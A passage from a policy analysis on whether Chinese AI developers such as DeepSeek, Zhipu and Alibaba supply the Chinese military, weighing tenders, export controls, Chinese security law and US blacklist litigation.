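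Sun concludes from figures like these that private firms deliver most of China's military AI, but many of their contracts are small, and the large ones still go to the state-owned arms conglomerates. Among the repeat winners, state-owned enterprises received contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for private vendors, and the average state contract was more than four times as large. About a quarter of the notices give no value, but that would not easily explain so wide a gap.

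Few of the prominent private contract winners are known for language models. Apart from iFlytek Digital, they include PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone company Chengdu JOUAV Automation. iFlytek Digital comes closest to a leading model developer because of its ties to iFlytek, which makes the Spark models. CSET's definition of AI also covers robots, virtual reality and logistics systems, so a high count of AI contracts does not show that the PLA was buying many language models.

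The ranking does not show whether a model developer supplied the PLA. A developer might be among the many organisations that won only one contract, which CSET did not study individually, or might have licensed its model to the integrator named in the notice. The data also end just before demand for DeepSeek's models surged, as the company released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

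### Tenders from 2025 and 2026

More recent examples come from two American sources, both of which use the documents to argue for restrictions on Chinese AI. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) describes tenders for systems that would use DeepSeek or Qwen. A joint report published that November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, but it also covers military purchasing. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the notices in the joint report.

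| Date of notice | Models named | What the buyer wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models for a military office network, adaptable for local use | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
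| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for developing a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
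| 10 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also describe two undated requests, one for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and one for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. All of these documents show what the PLA wanted, and the May 2026 notice was only a request for comments, which comes before a tender. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "deploying" these models, but their examples are requests, and they caution that comprehensive claims about adoption can't be drawn from the documents.

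Both sources describe a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attacks and defence. The two notices may belong to the same project. In each, the buyer wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which suggests a shared text. But the CSET notice is from March 2025, and the one in the House report is from 10 July, with no year given by IANS. The PLA may have reissued the tender, or a second unit may have copied the first one's specification. Until someone matches the buyers or project numbers, it is safer to treat the notices as evidence of only one project. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

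The laboratory that requested Nvidia chips in May 2025 may also have wanted to run an American base model. It may have meant DeepSeek's only model with 70 billion parameters, which is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. A count of tenders by brand would record this as demand for DeepSeek and leave out Meta.

The published description in the GLM notice does not establish whether the buyer downloaded a model for its closed military network or bought a private installation from Zhipu. By October 2024, Zhipu had published some of its smaller GLM models, but it kept its most capable ones closed and sold private installations that ran on customers' own machines. Either option could have met the buyer's needs. Zhipu would have had no role in a download, while a private installation would have required a contract and probably help from Zhipu's engineers.

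By 2026 buyers were naming several models at once, and one would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. Buyers seem to have regarded leading Chinese models as largely interchangeable. The developers of all four model families in the May 2026 request publish weights, so an integrator could have built the whole system without contacting any of those developers.

It is difficult to tell how typical these examples are. Probasco and colleagues found that many of the tenders from 2023 and 2024 had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and judged that many were probably trial purchases. The tenders do not show whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, and they are no longer online for others to check. McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of the PLA's purchases of language models, but it was not among the September 2026 publications on CSET's list of reports. Their April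 article gives no totals for each model, so it does not show whether Qwen has caught up with DeepSeek. It also does not show how many of the requests ended in a contract.

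## Whether military use of a model makes its developer a supplier

Most of the papers and tenders described so far show that someone in the PLA or the arms industry used a commercial model, or wanted to. Using an open-weight model does not show that its developer supplies the PLA, because anyone can use such a model without the developer knowing or agreeing to help. Two PLA researchers helped build ChatBIT on Llama, although Meta's terms did not allow such a project. Few people would call Meta a PLA supplier because of this.

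American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support, IANS reported. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

Offering a model to everybody, knowing that some users will be unwelcome, is different from providing it to a particular army. This distinction still applies when a developer keeps publishing models after learning that an army uses them, as Meta did when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after the news about ChatBIT. The argument is weaker for closed models, because their developers take part in every use.

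### How much a tender shows

A PLA tender that names a model is still evidence that the model's developer supplies the PLA, but it is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 model developers supply the PLA, and that PLA tenders name open-weight models from 45 percent of the suppliers and 30 percent of the others. The tenders would then name models from 90 suppliers and 240 non-suppliers. A developer whose model appears in a tender would therefore have a 90 in 330 chance of being a supplier, or 27 percent, compared with 20 percent for developers overall.

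A contract naming the developer itself is much stronger evidence. Suppose investigators find one for 50 percent of the suppliers and 2 percent of the others. The 2 percent might be cases where they confused two companies or the deal fell through. A supplier is then 25 times as likely as a non-supplier to be named. The contracts name 100 suppliers and 16 non-suppliers, so finding a contract raises the chance that a developer is a supplier from 20 percent to 86 percent.

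The real figures are unknown, but buyers probably name popular free models far more often than contracts name the models' developers. This is because buyers will name such a model whether or not they deal with its developer, while few contracts name a company that has no part in the deal.

More tenders add limited evidence, because the model's popularity could explain all of them. Ten tenders would raise the 20 percent to 94 percent only if each counted as separate evidence. The more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military purchasing records are not separate evidence either, for the same reason.

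Finding no contract should lower the estimated chance that a developer is a supplier, but how far depends on how much the PLA publishes. If half of suppliers have a public contract, as in the example, a developer without one has an 11 percent chance of being a supplier. If only a tenth do, and suppliers are still 25 times as likely as non-suppliers to have one, the chance falls only to 18 percent.

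### Labels or chips

People can draw opposite lessons from this. One is that governments should not call a company a military supplier just because an army uses its model. A rule that made DeepSeek a supplier on that evidence would also make Meta one, and it would punish companies for publishing their work.

McFaul and Bresnick, by contrast, conclude that the lack of a contract between the PLA and a developer should give Washington little reassurance, because the PLA can also get civilian AI by adopting open models. They argue for limiting China's access to advanced American computing power. China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, and the laboratories trained many of them on American-designed chips, so limiting access would slow the laboratories and therefore the PLA.

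The PLA also seeks the chips for itself. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Another request, a year later, was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". The question of PLA access to these chips became more pressing in December 2025, when the Trump administration opened a licensing route for exports of the more powerful H200 to China.

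Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, and the requests show that some PLA units want Nvidia's products, though not that the PLA depends on them. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of use and that many of the documents require domestic technology.

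The case for chip limits is strongest where the PLA needs the newest models, as it may for cyber operations. It is weaker for translation and office work, because published models can already do these jobs and no export control can recall them. Chip limits also would not stop the PLA from downloading American models, as the makers of ChatBIT did. But they are easier to justify than a blacklist, because a government can point to what the chips make possible without having to show that any developer deals with the PLA.

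### Whether the comparison with Meta holds

The most serious objection to comparing DeepSeek with Meta is that a Chinese company may be unable to refuse the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. The bodies that can ask for this help include military intelligence. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when police and state security bodies lawfully seek data.

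These duties are broad, but they do not amount to a general duty to arm the PLA. An intelligence unit could plausibly use the 2017 law to demand user records or help from engineers, but it is less clear that a military buyer could use it to make a company build a targeting system. Kania and Laskai found no law that explicitly requires companies to hand over technology.

The state also has less formal means of control. A May 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) argues that the Communist Party controls companies through internal Party committees and "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights. A Chinese company is also unlikely to resist a state security body in public the way Apple resisted the FBI in 2016, when it fought a court order to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone.

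All this is a reason to suspect Chinese developers more than American ones, but a duty to assist does not prove that a company has assisted. Every Chinese company has the same duty, including those with nothing the PLA wants. In the invented example, the duty affects the starting estimate but not how strongly a tender counts as evidence. Someone who gives Meta a 1 percent chance of supplying the PLA should raise it to about 1.5 percent after seeing a tender that names Llama. Someone who starts at 50 percent for a Chinese developer should go to 60 percent after seeing a similar tender for its model, so most of the gap between the two final estimates comes from the starting estimates.

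The companies' licences differ less than the comparison suggests. DeepSeek's licence for its early models, including the original V3, also forbade "military use in any way". The company dropped such restrictions when it released R1 in January 2025 under the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

TRS, the military contractor, said it had adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024. If DeepSeek's standard licence covered that model, the earlier ban means TRS either broke the licence or had DeepSeek's permission. Permission would be evidence of a supplier relationship, but no public record shows whether DeepSeek gave it. DeepSeek is not known to have objected, whereas Meta publicly called PLA use of Llama unauthorised. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of consent, though, because a Chinese company would take a risk by publicly telling the PLA to stop.

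### Claims of direct dealing

American officials have made more specific accusations against three Chinese developers. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this went "above and beyond open-source access" and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. If that is true, DeepSeek is a military supplier in the ordinary sense.

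The official spoke anonymously and, in the published account, did not identify an institution, a contract or a date. The official also cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing records, but Reuters could not verify them. That figure matches the one Haver published the same month, so both may come from the same source. The statement about services is better evidence because officials may have intelligence that outsiders lack, but nobody outside the government can check it.

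The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters. The foreign ministry had said in February 2025 that China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but that statement does not address what Chinese law requires of them.

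Two House committees found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, IANS reported. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu.

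American intelligence agencies use that phrase when their information is credible and plausible but too weak or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. Here it applies to the claim that a channel exists. The committees did not report what the visitors discussed, so the visitors may have been buying a service, assessing a model or making demands that Zhipu resisted.

The visits are still better evidence of dealings with Zhipu than a tender that names GLM, because nobody has to visit an office to download a model. A cyber unit also had an obvious reason to be interested. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Repeated visits suggest that the bureau wanted something beyond the published weights, such as technical help or an unreleased model,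 but the published findings do not establish that Zhipu provided either.

Alibaba faces the most serious accusation, but the public evidence for it is poor. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused the company of helping the Chinese military target the United States, including by providing access to customer data and AI services. The newspaper could not independently verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the company has denied any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. Even if the memo is right, it would not show that Alibaba was involved in the PLA's use of Qwen, because much of what it describes concerns the company's data and other services.

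### The American legal test

The US government can call a business a "Chinese military company" without proving that it sold anything to the PLA. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of such companies that operate in the United States. The definition covers agents of the PLA, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in a case brought by the drone maker DJI. It also covers any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base".

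A company can qualify as a contributor by "knowingly receiving assistance from the Government of China" through science and technology efforts that China's military-industrial planners initiated. Judge Garcia (2026) explains in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that Congress widened the definition in 2024 to include companies affiliated with the PLA or with the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises, and companies that the Chinese government has named "Single Champions", an industrial honour.

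Much of this definition concerns state support for a company rather than the company's work for the PLA, so a developer could meet parts of it without ever dealing with the military. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help China's leading AI developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Whether such support meets the definition would depend on its links to military planning.

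The DJI case tested how broadly the Pentagon can apply the definition. In September 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld DJI's listing. "Whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant," he wrote, as quoted in B2B News' *US keeps DJI on list of Chinese military-related firms* (2025). He relied instead on the technology's substantial military applications, citing adapted DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

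By that reasoning, a ban on military use like Meta's would not keep a Chinese AI developer off the list, and almost any capable language model would count as having military applications. Meta would stay off the list because it lacks the required ties to the Chinese state.

DJI appealed. It argued that a state honour and a technology with both civilian and military uses were not enough to justify a military label, especially since Friedman had rejected the claims of ownership, control or direct military links (DroneDJ, 2025).

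In August 2026 the appeals court gave DJI a partial victory, but accepted that the company had knowingly received state assistance. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, a status that brings subsidies and tax benefits. DJI said it had never received assistance through that status, but the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to infer that it had.

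The appeals court would not uphold the finding that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out every word of its explanation except the heading, and Judge Garcia wrote that the lower court could not substitute its own reasons. The lower court must now reconsider the finding and may examine the classified explanation. The appeals court did not decide whether military applications are enough to make a company a contributor, or whether a company's ban on military use matters.

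The court also did not decide whether the law requires a separate contribution. Both sides agreed that it does, so the judges assumed it. If another court finds that it does not, some kinds of state assistance could be enough on their own to put a company on the list.

The Pentagon added three major Chinese AI developers to the list, Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. For Alibaba and Baidu, it cited direct or indirect ties to the state-assets commission or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Herald Business, and it described both companies as contributors to military-civil fusion. Those grounds do not depend on the PLA's use of Qwen or of Baidu's models. Baidu called the accusations "entirely baseless", SpaceWar reported.

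Zhipu is on a different blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying its AI research advanced China's military modernisation.

A Section 1260H listing bars a company from contracts with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, though it is not a formal sanction. From 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy the company's products through third parties. Alibaba sued in June 2026, arguing that the Pentagon had listed it without substantial evidence or explanation and had violated its rights to due process and free speech (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). Dang's report appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

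In October a judge ordered the government not to deny Pentagon contracts to companies for doing business with Alibaba's lobbyists. The order makes it easier for Alibaba to keep lobbyists in Washington but does not remove the company from the list. In August a federal court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec while its case continued, according to Baptista and Chen.
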